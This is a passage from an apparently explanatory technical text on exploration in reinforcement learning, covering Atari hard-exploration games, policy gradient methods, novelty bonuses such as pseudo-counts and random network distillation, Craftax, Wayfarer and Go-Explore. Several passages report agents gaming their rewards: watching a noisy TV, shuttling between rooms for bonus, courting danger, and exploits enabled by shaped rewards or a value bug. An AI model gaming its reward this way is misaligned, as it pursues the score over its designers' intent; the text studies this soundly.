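Skiing is one of several such cases. The 2021 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues lists the best earlier scores on eleven games, including scores by agents with novelty bonuses. On seven of them, no earlier algorithm had matched the average human. Four of these seven (Berzerk, Bowling, Centipede and Skiing) are not on Bellemare and colleagues' 2016 list of 17 hard-exploration games. So a low score alone is poor evidence that an agent could not find the rewards.

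Policy gradient agents can waste a rare success in a different way, because they train on each batch of episodes only briefly before discarding it. In the Atari experiments in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026), PPO makes four passes over each batch. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the setting used in these experiments, the agent gains nothing from raising an action's probability by more than about 10 per cent.

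On a route with 20 uncertain choices, one success can then make the whole route up to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely. A behaviour that came up once in 500,000 attempts could then come up as often as once in about 75,000. The agent still has to play tens of thousands of episodes before the next success, and training on those may undo the gain.

### A robot arm that never found its reward

A simulated robot arm provides a cleaner test. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) gave it the task of picking up an object and putting it on one particular shelf out of four, two of which are behind latched doors. The agent controls the arm's nine joints independently and gets a reward only when the object is on the right shelf. PPO trained on this task for a billion frames without receiving a reward.

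This result is easier to interpret than DQN's zero, because it is entirely a failure to find.

The task is also hard for reasons unrelated to undirected exploration. A second agent, trained with a bonus for reaching new situations, including rewards for touching the object, also found no reward in a billion frames. It never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore, which returns to saved states and then acts at random, found a way to reach all four shelves, so random actions can solve the task if they start from the right place.

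How much does a failure like this prove about the next attempt? The earlier formula for n failures in a row, (1 − P)ⁿ, also holds for whole training runs. The largest P that still gives this outcome at least a 5 per cent chance is

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit on P at 95 per cent confidence. After one failed run the limit is 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. It falls to 45 per cent after five failures and about 14 per cent after 20. Pushing it below 1 per cent would take 299 failures in a row.

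Even 20 failed runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If the true probability of success were 14 per cent, another 20 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

The limit also applies only to further runs of the same kind. If successes come at a steady rate during training, 20 failures at the original length give a limit of 78 per cent for a run ten times as long.

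Changing the starting policy can matter even more. If the arm can already grasp, it only has to discover the second half of the task. Roboticists often make grasping easier by restricting the arm's range of motion, which also reduces the exploration needed to reach the reward.

A developer whose agent finds nothing for a billion frames will probably also change the reward, adding points for partial progress such as getting closer to the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that such additions are a common cause of unintended behaviour. A household robot that earns points for getting closer to a coffee machine might drive through a wall to reach it. Twenty failures under the sparse reward are no evidence that an agent will avoid such behaviour under the new one, which rewards different behaviours, some of them easy to find.

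### Learning more from each success

Later agents did much better on Atari games without a new way to explore. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which explores by sampling actions from its policy, with a small entropy bonus. DreamerV2's median score over 55 games was at human level after 200 million frames with sticky actions.

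DreamerV2 learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It trains the model on stored experience, then trains its policy only on sequences that the model generates. At each update, the model predicts 15 steps ahead from each of 2,500 moments in the stored experience.

This lets the agent learn more from a reward it has already found, because one update can spread the reward's value back over many steps. DreamerV2 also replaces the older copy of its value network every 100 updates, compared with every 10,000 in DQN. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a reward 500 choices away keeps 61 per cent of its value, compared with less than 1 per cent under DQN's factor of 0.99.

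None of this helps the agent much in finding a reward it has never seen. The model learns to predict rewards from the agent's own experience, so if those rewards are all zero, the rewards in the imagined games will mostly be zero too. The model may also fail to predict a reward that appears only a few times in the stored data.

DreamerV2 trained for as many frames as DQN and with the same reward, the game score, so its algorithm must account for most of the improvement. This supports the suspicion that some earlier low scores came from poor learning. The improvement isn't evidence that undirected exploration reaches distant rewards, because an agent could have a human-level median over 55 games by reaching the human level on 28 and scoring nothing on the other 27.

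### More randomness on hard-exploration games

An agent that rarely reaches a distant reward through random variation might do better with more variation. Nishimori and colleagues tested this with RePPO, a version of PPO that keeps its policy random for longer without an entropy bonus.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward of one attempt. RePPO is based on the expected best result of m attempts, which favours trying different actions when the agent is unsure which is best. Repeating an action whose result is certain adds nothing, but a different action might turn out better. Because m can be fractional, researchers can finely adjust how random the policy stays.

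For a choice between two actions with known rewards of 1 and 0, the quantity to maximise is

J = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ,

where p is the probability of the better action. With m at 1, this is simply p, the ordinary average reward. Following the gradient through a softmax, as in the earlier two-action example, gives

dp/dt = 2m p²(1 − p)^(m+1).

When p is small, this is m times the ordinary rate. If m is 1.4, a rare action gains probability 40 per cent faster, but the rate still depends on the square of p. An action that starts with a probability of 1 in a million needs about 360,000 units of training time to reach one half, instead of 500,000. Near certainty, training is slower than usual. At p = 0.99, the policy changes only about a fifth as fast, so the agent keeps trying the other action for longer.

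In the experiments, Nishimori and colleagues found that RePPO's behaviour looked more like added randomness than directed exploration. Its exploration could in principle be directed, because the objective favours actions whose value is uncertain.

RePPO and PPO were each trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds, on ten Atari games with dense rewards from the hard-exploration group. The set matches the 2016 list except that Battle Zone replaces Bank Heist. The agents that explored least scored highest. PPO did better without an entropy bonus, and RePPO did best with m at 0.9 or 1.0. At 1.2 and 1.4, the policy stayed more random, as intended, but scores were lower.

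Nishimori and colleagues suggest that these games may need relatively little exploration. That is plausible, since all ten have dense rewards and an agent can keep improving for a long time by collecting nearby points. The ten did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall. But the result is also consistent with these games needing a kind of exploration that random actions don't provide. An agent that acts more randomly makes more mistakes, with no benefit if the extra randomness doesn't take it anywhere new. Training for 10 million steps may also be too short for exploration to improve scores.

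More randomness did help in other games. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, RePPO scored best with m between 1.2 and 1.4. So the label "hard exploration" is a poor guide to how much randomness an agent needs, at least in games with dense rewards.

### Longer training and denser rewards in Craftax

Craftax is better for studying the effects of long training, because it runs fast enough for agents to play billions of steps. In this survival game, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights through a series of increasingly deep floors. The game generates a new world for each episode, so the agent can't memorise a route. It rewards 67 achievements, from simple ones near the start to defeating the creatures on the deepest floors, and the maximum return is 226.

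The achievements form chains, with rewards along the way. An agent that has learned to make a tool gets a reward for it and can then stumble on something the tool makes possible. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the attempts needed for each achievement add up instead of multiplying, so this is the kind of game where undirected exploration is most likely to go far.

Nishimori and colleagues trained several agents on Craftax for a billion steps. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained PPO for up to two billion steps, with a transformer network that lets the agent use what it saw earlier in the episode. They compared it with an agent that also practised on a curriculum of easier tasks chosen to match its progress. That agent often started these tasks with progress it had made in earlier episodes.

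| Agent | Training steps | Average return | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no entropy bonus | 1 billion | 21.0 | 9.3% |
| PPO with entropy bonus | 1 billion | 26.4 | 11.7% |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 1 billion | 26.8 | 11.9% |
| PPO with transformer | 1 billion | 36.6 | 16.2% |
| PPO with transformer | 2 billion | 41.9 | 18.5% |
| PPO with transformer and curriculum | 2 billion | 46.7 | 20.7% |

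Undirected exploration matters here. Without an entropy bonus, PPO's policy became almost predictable within the first tenth of training, and its final score was about five points lower than that of PPO with the bonus. RePPO did as well as PPO with the entropy bonus. Nishimori and colleagues also added a novelty bonus to PPO with the entropy bonus, which did not noticeably change its score.

The network seems to matter more. At a billion steps, PPO with a transformer scores about ten points higher than ordinary PPO with an entropy bonus, although the two teams also used different settings. Doubling the training added about five points. Two measurements are too few to predict what ten times as much training would do, especially in a game where reaching a new floor makes a new group of rewards available.

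Even the agent with the curriculum did not earn the achievements on the deepest floors. Zhu and colleagues point out that reaching a floor and learning what to do there are separate problems. An agent that reaches a floor once in a thousand episodes gets very little practice there, perhaps too little to learn from.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a standard PPO agent trained for much longer, 10 billion steps, on Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game. Training beyond that point brought diminishing gains. By then the agent completed almost every achievement in each episode. The exceptions were eating a plant and collecting a diamond, which come last in their chains. The agent collected a diamond in 35 per cent of 10,000 test episodes.

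Those test episodes lasted about 944 steps on average, so 10 billion steps correspond to roughly ten million episodes. An agent that now succeeds in a third of its episodes must have found its first diamond long ago. Its remaining difficulty is learning to get one reliably, or perhaps the layout of some worlds. The dense rewards lead the agent most of the way to the diamond, and the long training gives it enough attempts to cover the rest. Pitfall has no chain of rewards between the start and a treasure, so the same amount of training would probably achieve far less there.

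In Craftax, too, agents with similar total scores can differ widely in rare behaviour. Zhu and colleagues compared two curricula that used the same language model to write practice tasks. One of them had extra rules about which tasks the agent was ready for. The average return was 43.9 without the extra rules and 44.0 with them. But the agents trained without the rules defeated a gnome warrior, an enemy on one of the lower floors, in 15 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.6 per cent for those trained with them. For gnome archers, the rates were 9 per cent and 0.09 per cent.

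One of the rules had kept the agents from starting their practice on lower floors. When Zhu and colleagues removed only that rule, the number of gnome warrior tasks starting on the second floor down or deeper rose from 0 of 25 to 32 of 33 in the pair of runs they compared. All three new agents then did better on four lower-floor skills than the earlier benchmark agent. Their average return rose by only about 1.5 points, so the change was easy to miss in the total score.

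## Novelty bonuses and learned skills

An agent without a novelty bonus gets nothing for entering a new room unless the room contains points. A novelty bonus rewards the visit itself. At each step, the agent trains on

r = e + βi,

where e is the reward from the game, i measures how new the situation is, and β sets how much novelty counts. The bonus places rewards along routes that had none. In the earlier illustration, an agent that passes each obstacle with probability 1/14 needs about 290 billion attempts to pass ten in a row. If it got a bonus after each obstacle and learned to pass that obstacle every time, it would need about 14 attempts for each one. That makes 140 in total, plus whatever practice the learning takes.

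Ecoffet and colleagues point out that agents with a novelty bonus still rely on random variation to find new states, and that the bonus then draws them back to those states. Their exploration counts as directed because the size of the bonus depends on what they have already seen.

### Pseudo-counts

Plain visit counts are of little use in an Atari game, where almost every screen is new. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues addressed this with the *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how often the agent has visited a screen that also counts visits to similar screens.

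The calculation starts with a *density model*, a program that gives each possible screen a probability based on the screens the agent has seen. Bellemare and colleagues shrink each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels. Their model gives each pixel a probability based on some of the pixels before it, then multiplies these to get the probability of the whole screen. When the agent reaches a screen, the model computes the screen's probability, ρ, trains on the screen once, and computes the probability again. The new value, ρ′, is normally a little higher.

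If the model were simply counting, and had seen this screen N times among n screens in total, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Bellemare and colleagues treat N and n as unknowns and solve for N:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

This N is the pseudo-count. Suppose two screens both have a probability of 1 in 1,000. If seeing the first screen once more raises its probability to 2 in 1,000, its pseudo-count is about 1. If seeing the second once more raises its probability only to 1.1 in 1,000, its pseudo-count is about 10, because the earlier estimate must already have been based on more evidence.

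The last step turns the pseudo-count into a bonus:

bonus = 0.05/√(N + 0.01).

The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100. The first key in Montezuma's Revenge is worth 1 to an agent that clips its rewards. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that a bonus proportional to 1/N fades too quickly to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

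They tested the method on Freeway with a chicken that alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up the road for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than the real counts, which by the end had reached about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. This difference matters little for exploration as long as rarer events get lower pseudo-counts.

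Bellemare and colleagues trained a version of DQN on Montezuma's Revenge for 50 million frames, with and without the bonus. The agent with the bonus learned to navigate 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the agent without it left most of the level unexplored. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of directed and undirected exploration in this game, since both agents had the same learning algorithm and the same amount of play. Both also used a change to DQN's training that improved results with or without the bonus, so that change cannot explain the difference.

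However, the effect depended on the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues added the same bonus to A3C and trained it on 60 games. Plain A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50 per cent on 15 of them, and the bonus reduced that number to ten. On Montezuma's Revenge, A3C with the bonus still scored far below what DQN did with it.

### Random network distillation

A density model is awkward to run when hundreds of copies of a game feed one agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced it with two neural networks. The first, the *target*, gets random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The second, the *predictor*, trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to produce the same numbers as the target. The bonus is the squared difference between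 them:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where x is the screen, f the target and f̂ the predictor. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on examples like those they have trained on, so the bonus is low on familiar screens and high on unfamiliar ones.

Prediction error would stop measuring novelty if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly, because it would then make no errors even on screens the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and measured its error on new pictures of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of examples rose, as a measure of novelty should.

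In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus jumped at moments a human player would also notice. In the first episode in which the agent found a torch, after passing through 17 rooms, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The largest spike came when the agent reached the torch.

Burda and colleagues combined RND (random network distillation) with PPO, which needs an estimate of future reward to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. They used two estimates, one for the game's points and one for the bonus, and added them. The estimate for points stops at game over, while the estimate for the bonus carries on into the next game. An agent that loses the game attempting a risky jump towards a secret room can still look for new rooms in the next one. If the bonus estimate stopped at game over, it would leave out those later rewards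 and make the agent too cautious.

The estimate for points needs to stop at game over instead. If it continued, the agent could profit from collecting an easy reward near the start, losing on purpose and starting again. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a bug once made the program carry the estimate for points past game over, and the researchers noticed only because the value estimates rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

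The two estimates also use different discount factors, 0.999 for points and 0.99 for the bonus. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, so part of RND's success comes from learning about distant rewards rather than from exploring.

To test the bonus alone, Burda and colleagues also trained agents without rewarding them for points. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In four out of five runs with the best settings, the agent scored 6,700 in its best episode, because picking up keys and opening doors leads to new places. An agent can evidently reach high-scoring behaviour without seeing the score if that behaviour leads to something new, and it could reach an unintended exploit in the same way.

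### What RND scored

Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO and with an older bonus that rewards the agent when it fails to predict the next screen. All three agents played with sticky actions, and most experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | Average human | PPO | PPO with next-screen bonus | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
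| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

RND made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, a small one on Gravitar, and none on Solaris or Pitfall. Plain PPO scored 2,497 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and Burda and colleagues estimate that even a random agent leaves the game's first room once every few million steps. They conclude that agents that never reliably left that room did not necessarily fail at exploration, since agents without special exploration methods can score about 2,500 points.

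The best RND run visited all 24 rooms and finished level one once, scoring 17,500. OpenAI reports that one run in ten did this. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent, so the result is only a rough guide to how often such an agent would find a distant exploit.

Other publications give a higher average for RND than 8,152. Ecoffet and colleagues, for example, report that the best agents with novelty bonuses averaged around 11,500. An anonymous draft of *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* gives that number as the average of five runs. Burda and colleagues later ran the same settings with ten different random seeds and got a very different result. They think a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, determine much of the final score, so a handful of lucky runs can raise the average. They had also changed their code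 between the two sets of runs, and they advise other researchers to compare against the later ones.

The agents that averaged 8,152 also differed in having a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier screens, while those that averaged 11,500 did not. *BeBold* (2020) reports a score of about 6,700 for RND without such a memory. The average for agents with memory rose to 10,070 when Burda and colleagues used more computing power, running 1,024 copies of the game at once for 16 billion frames. OpenAI reports that each of the nine runs at this scale found between 20 and 22 rooms.

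### How bonuses go wrong

Agents can earn a novelty bonus, like any other score, in ways its designers did not want. The best-known example is the *noisy TV problem*. Suppose an agent gets a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next screen. A television showing static is impossible to predict, so the agent can collect the bonus forever by watching it. OpenAI put such an agent in a simulated maze with a television that switched channels at random, and the agent got stuck watching it.

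In Montezuma's Revenge, sticky actions have an effect similar to the television's. Researchers introduced them to stop agents from memorising the game. When the agent stands at the edge of a room, it cannot know whether its next step will take it through the exit, because the game may repeat its previous action instead. The agent with the next-screen bonus ended up exploiting this uncertainty by moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, far less than PPO without any bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall.

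Random network distillation (RND) avoids the trap because its prediction target is deterministic. The target network always produces the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can learn that output whichever room the agent ends up in.

OpenAI describes milder cases from games in which agents received only a bonus for surprise. In Pong, an agent playing against the computer tried to prolong the rallies instead of winning. In Bowling, the bonus happened to match the aim of the game, and the agent played better than agents trained directly on clipped points, apparently because a strike makes the scoreboard flash in a way that is hard to predict.

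RND agents developed a habit that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started to play with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and climbed on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, and so are rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones. In Pitfall, by contrast, penalties can teach agents to stand still. An attraction to danger would be a serious problem in a robot, since a well-trained robot has little experience of accidents and would therefore find them novel.

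Novelty bonuses also do little to help an agent learn plans that require giving up immediate reward. Level one of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but is then used up, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. To reach them with two keys, the agent has to pass easier doors that would have given it points immediately. The reward is deceptive, and the extra novelty at the end is too small and too distant to make up for the lost points. RND agents rarely stumbled on the solution. Burda and colleagues distinguish this problem from local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, which their bonus handles well.

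A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent collects it, and exploration can stall while much of the game remains unseen. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to *detachment*, in which the agent loses track of a promising area, and *derailment*, in which random actions throw it off course on the way back.

### Results on other games

Most researchers tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then reported results on the same game, often with a different learning algorithm and amount of training from earlier work. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared several bonuses under the same conditions in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each bonus to Rainbow, a value-based agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and trained it five times per game, for 200 million frames each time, with sticky actions. The bonuses were RND, two kinds of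 pseudo-count, and ICM, which measures errors in predicting the parts of the next screen that the agent's actions affect. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow with ε-greedy and with the noisy networks described earlier.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points and clearly beat the two undirected methods, which ICM beat only slightly. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, so the learning algorithm and longer training probably contributed much to its higher score in 2018.

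On the other six hard-exploration games with sparse rewards, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, except that ε-greedy did significantly better on Gravitar. These are average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training:

| Game | ε-greedy | Noisy networks | RND | Pseudo-count | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
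| Gravitar | 1,148 | 904 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,493 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Pitfall | −4 | −5 | −4 | −14 | −13 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 96 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,064 | 2,347 | 1,921 | 2,076 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,220 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 |

The pseudo-counts in this table use the same type of density model as in 2016. ICM's 12,156 on Private Eye stands out, but one or two high scores can greatly raise an average of five runs.

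The ε-greedy column is the most relevant to what undirected exploration misses. In Freeway and Venture, ε-greedy scored higher than the average human, although both games are on the 2016 list of hard-exploration games. Taïga and colleagues explain that these games were labelled hard-exploration because DQN did badly on them, and that stronger learners with the same exploration no longer do. Even on Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow with ε-greedy found some rewards, whereas DQN had scored zero. Pitfall was the only one of the seven games on which every method failed.

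Over the full set of 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few games and lowered them by about as much on others. Noisy networks, which are undirected, were the only method to improve noticeably on ε-greedy overall. To check whether tuning the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge had made them too strong for easier games, Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one of the pseudo-counts on five other games, but the results hardly changed.

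More training did not help much either. When Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores kept rising on the easier games but levelled off or fell on most of the hard ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, only RND continued to improve. They suggest that a bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress.

They also suggest why the bonuses added so little. Rainbow trains more often on stored moments that it predicted badly, so it can learn from a rare reward without returning to it repeatedly, while a weaker agent needs the bonus to bring it back to the reward. On this view, some of the early success of novelty bonuses came from making up for slow learning, the same weakness that held back DQN. However, the comparison leaves out methods that the bonuses' inventors had used alongside them, such as RND's separate value estimates, so it measures the bonuses alone rather than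 the best agents built with them.

### Better measures of novelty

Much of a screen has nothing to do with where the agent is or what it can do. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore counted positions instead of whole screens. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. To do this, the network has to attend to the part of the screen that the agent controls, usually the character. The location of that part gives the character's position on a nine-by-nine grid.

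The count then combines this position with the type of room and the points collected so far. Including the points makes a familiar place count as new after the agent picks something up. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that has just taken the key gets new bonuses for walking back towards the doors. PPO with this bonus reached an average of 11,618 points over three runs of two billion frames with sticky actions. Without the bonus, it scored 29. This low baseline exaggerates the gain, since Burda and colleagues got 2,497 from their own version of PPO. The 11,618 is also the highest average at any point in training, while the 8,152 for RND is the average at the end.

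The quality of the position estimate made a big difference in Private Eye. Choi and colleagues also tested the bonus with A2C, a relative of A3C. The agent scored 5,316 with learned positions and 24,296 with true positions read from the console's memory. *BeBold* rewards the agent for crossing from explored regions into unexplored ones. In early tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored about 10,000 after two billion frames.

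None of these agents collected treasure in Pitfall. In 2020, DeepMind's Never Give Up agent became the first to do so without demonstrations or hand-written knowledge of the game, averaging 8,400 points. It combines two novelty bonuses. The first depends on how much the current screen differs from earlier ones in the same episode, so the bonus for each place returns when a new game starts. The second is an RND bonus that fades over the whole of training and multiplies the first. As in the work of Choi and colleagues, a network trained to guess the agent's actions is used to pick out the parts of the screen that matter. The agent learns a family of policies at once, from one that pursues only points to others that give novelty a large weight.

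Agent57, also from 2020, learns which of these policies to use at each stage of training and estimates the value of points and novelty with separate networks. It was the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It scored about 9,400 on Montezuma's Revenge and 18,800 on Pitfall, both well below a human expert's score. Agent57 played without sticky actions and needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human level on every game. In 2022, a successor, MEME, did it with 390 million, about 200 times fewer.

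BYOL-Hindsight (2022) returned to the problem of noise. Like the agent stuck between two rooms, it predicts the future, but its predictor also receives a summary of whatever could not have been known beforehand, such as whether the game repeated the last action. The remaining error comes from things the agent could still learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, it explored better than its predecessor, BYOL-Explore, with sticky actions and equally well without them.

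These later results weaken any claim that agents exploring by novelty can't reach Pitfall's treasures. The amount of training experience needed was very high at first, but it fell by a factor of 200 within about two years.

### Wayfarer and learned skills

An agent can also explore further by learning skills that each carry it a long way. Researchers call these skills *options*, and each consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado presented Wayfarer, which learns such options from its own experience without using the score.

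Wayfarer first looks for features of the screen that change slowly as it plays. Imagine every state of the game as a point, with links between states that follow each other directly. A feature u gives each state a number, and Wayfarer looks for features that keep

Σ w(s, s′) · (u(s) − u(s′))²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over pairs of states and w is the strength of the link between them. Additional conditions prevent the features from all being constant or identical.

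Suppose a game has two rooms with ten states each. Every state is linked to every other state in its room, and a single link through a doorway joins the rooms. A feature that is −1 in one room and 1 in the other changes only across the doorway, so the sum is 4. A feature that splits each room into two halves changes across 50 links, so the sum is at least 200. The slowest feature therefore shows which room the agent is in, and any skill that changes it has to take the agent through the doorway.

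Wayfarer learns two skills from each feature, one rewarded for increasing it and one for decreasing it, so five useful features give ten skills. A separate network predicts, with some noise, how many points will follow from each skill and each of the 18 ordinary actions, and the agent picks the best. A skill has a one in five chance of stopping at every step, so it lasts five steps on average. The features change as the agent reaches new places, which changes the skills too.

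A slow feature may have nothing to do with the agent. When Lintunen and Machado learned features directly from the screen in Freeway, the slowest one followed the two slowest cars, so it would have rewarded a skill for traffic the agent could not influence. This resembles the noisy TV problem, except that the distraction is predictable. Wayfarer avoids it much as Choi and colleagues did, by also training the feature network to infer the agent's actions, which makes the feature follow the chicken that the agent controls.

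Wayfarer has features of both directed and undirected exploration. It has no novelty bonus, keeps no count of visits, and chooses skills based on predicted points and random noise. But its exploration is closer to the directed kind in that the skills come from a model of where the agent has been and take it to places that step-by-step randomness would rarely reach.

Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer on ten games with sticky actions, using five runs of 200 million frames per game. They compared its scores with published results for several agents, including Rainbow and DreamerV3. This table gives the median of the runs, followed by the average in brackets.

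| Game | Average human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 (40) | 2,524 (1,829) | 5,108 (4,187) |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 (160) | 39,990 (26,287) | 40,468 (34,418) |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1,625 (1,619) |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | −3 (−3) |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,734 (−14,730) | −29,924 (−29,961) | −29,730 (−29,709) |

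Rainbow was tested under easier conditions, without sticky actions and with a signal for lost lives, so the comparison may underrate Wayfarer. In Skiing, where the hard part is working out which action caused a penalty, Wayfarer did worse than random play, which scores about −17,100.

On Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer's typical run beats the average human, but its average score does not. Its scores are about the same as the 5,000 that Taïga and colleagues got from Rainbow with RND or pseudo-counts, using sticky actions and the same number of frames. Wayfarer therefore improves only on agents without a novelty bonus in this game.

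Private Eye, in which a detective drives through a city to collect evidence, shows more clearly what the skills can do. An early milestone is finding a gun, which takes about 600 correct decisions with ordinary actions. If only one sequence of actions worked, an agent that made each decision correctly 90 per cent of the time would complete it about once in 3 × 10²⁷ attempts. After only 6 per cent of training, a single Wayfarer skill led all the way to the gun.

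DreamerV3 complicates this. It has no novelty bonus and no such skills, yet its median score on Private Eye is almost the same as Wayfarer's. Its lower average means that some of its runs did much worse, but an undirected agent with a good learning algorithm did reach rewards that Rainbow missed when it scored about 100 points. There must be easier ways to reach those rewards than a single fixed sequence, so the number of decisions on a route is a poor guide to how likely random exploration is to miss the reward at its end.

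The skills also work in rooms the agent has never visited. Lintunen and Machado placed Wayfarer in other rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after 0.4 per cent of its training, when it had seen only the first room. One skill still took it down ladders and another still took it towards ropes, and with both it avoided the deadly skulls. In the first room, the agent can reach the key with a handful of skills instead of about 70 separate actions.

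Lintunen and Machado tested how much the skills contributed by training the agent without them for 100 million frames. The full agent's median score across the ten games, relative to human players, was 2.5 times as high. Another version used skills only as random exploratory moves and did not learn which ones led to points. It did about as well as the full agent on the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall.

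In Pitfall, one of Wayfarer's skills crosses a deadly pool, another jumps over holes and climbs back out when it falls in, and a third travels underground. Wayfarer had learned all three after a fifth of its training, but it never scored above zero. Lintunen and Machado had switched off the stopping rule so they could watch these skills at length. In normal play, a skill has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of running for 100 steps without stopping, so the agent must choose the same skill repeatedly to use it for that long. Until the agent has found a treasure, its predictions of future points don't favor repeating a skill.

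## Saving states, returning to them and exploring from there

Nearly all the agents described so far start each game from the beginning, so they must return to the edge of what they have explored before they can find anything new. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues argued that exploration often fails during this return. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, saves states of the game, goes back to them directly and explores from there.

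### Detachment and derailment

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising place to explore. For example, an agent with a novelty bonus might start each episode between the entrances to two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east one and explores all of it, because that maze is novel too. By then its network has probably forgotten the way through the west maze, since training on new experience tends to overwrite earlier learning. The agent has also used up the bonus along the first half of the west maze, so it has no incentive to return to where it stopped.

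Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that restoring the exploration bonus over time would help, since the agent could lose track of the same place again. That may be too pessimistic, because in 2020 the Never Give Up agent collected treasure in Pitfall using a bonus for each place that is restored with every new game.

*Derailment* happens when an agent's random actions stop it from getting back to a place it has already reached. Suppose the way back takes 300 correct choices, the agent has learned them all, and any of the other 17 actions kills it at each step. With ε at 0.1, the agent gets back about once in 8 trillion attempts. With ε at 0.01, it gets back in about 6 per cent of attempts, but it hardly explores when it arrives.

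If the next discovery takes three particular actions that the agent does not currently prefer, the chance of getting back and then making the discovery is

(1 − 17ε/18)³⁰⁰ · (ε/18)³.

The best value of ε is close to 0.01, which gives a chance of about 1 in 100 billion of making the discovery. An agent that returned without random actions and then acted completely at random would make it once in 5,832 attempts. In real games, an agent can often take many wrong actions and still succeed, so the gap is usually smaller, but any single value of ε is still a compromise between returning and exploring.

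A policy gradient agent could return to a known state and explore from there if it acted predictably in familiar places and randomly in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, so the agent may act just as predictably in a room it has never seen. An entropy bonus does not solve the problem, because it encourages randomness everywhere, including on the way back.

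### How Go-Explore explores

Go-Explore keeps an *archive* of states it has visited. Storing every slightly different screen would be impractical, so it groups similar states into *cells* and keeps one state per cell. The simplest version shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and screens that then look identical belong to the same cell.

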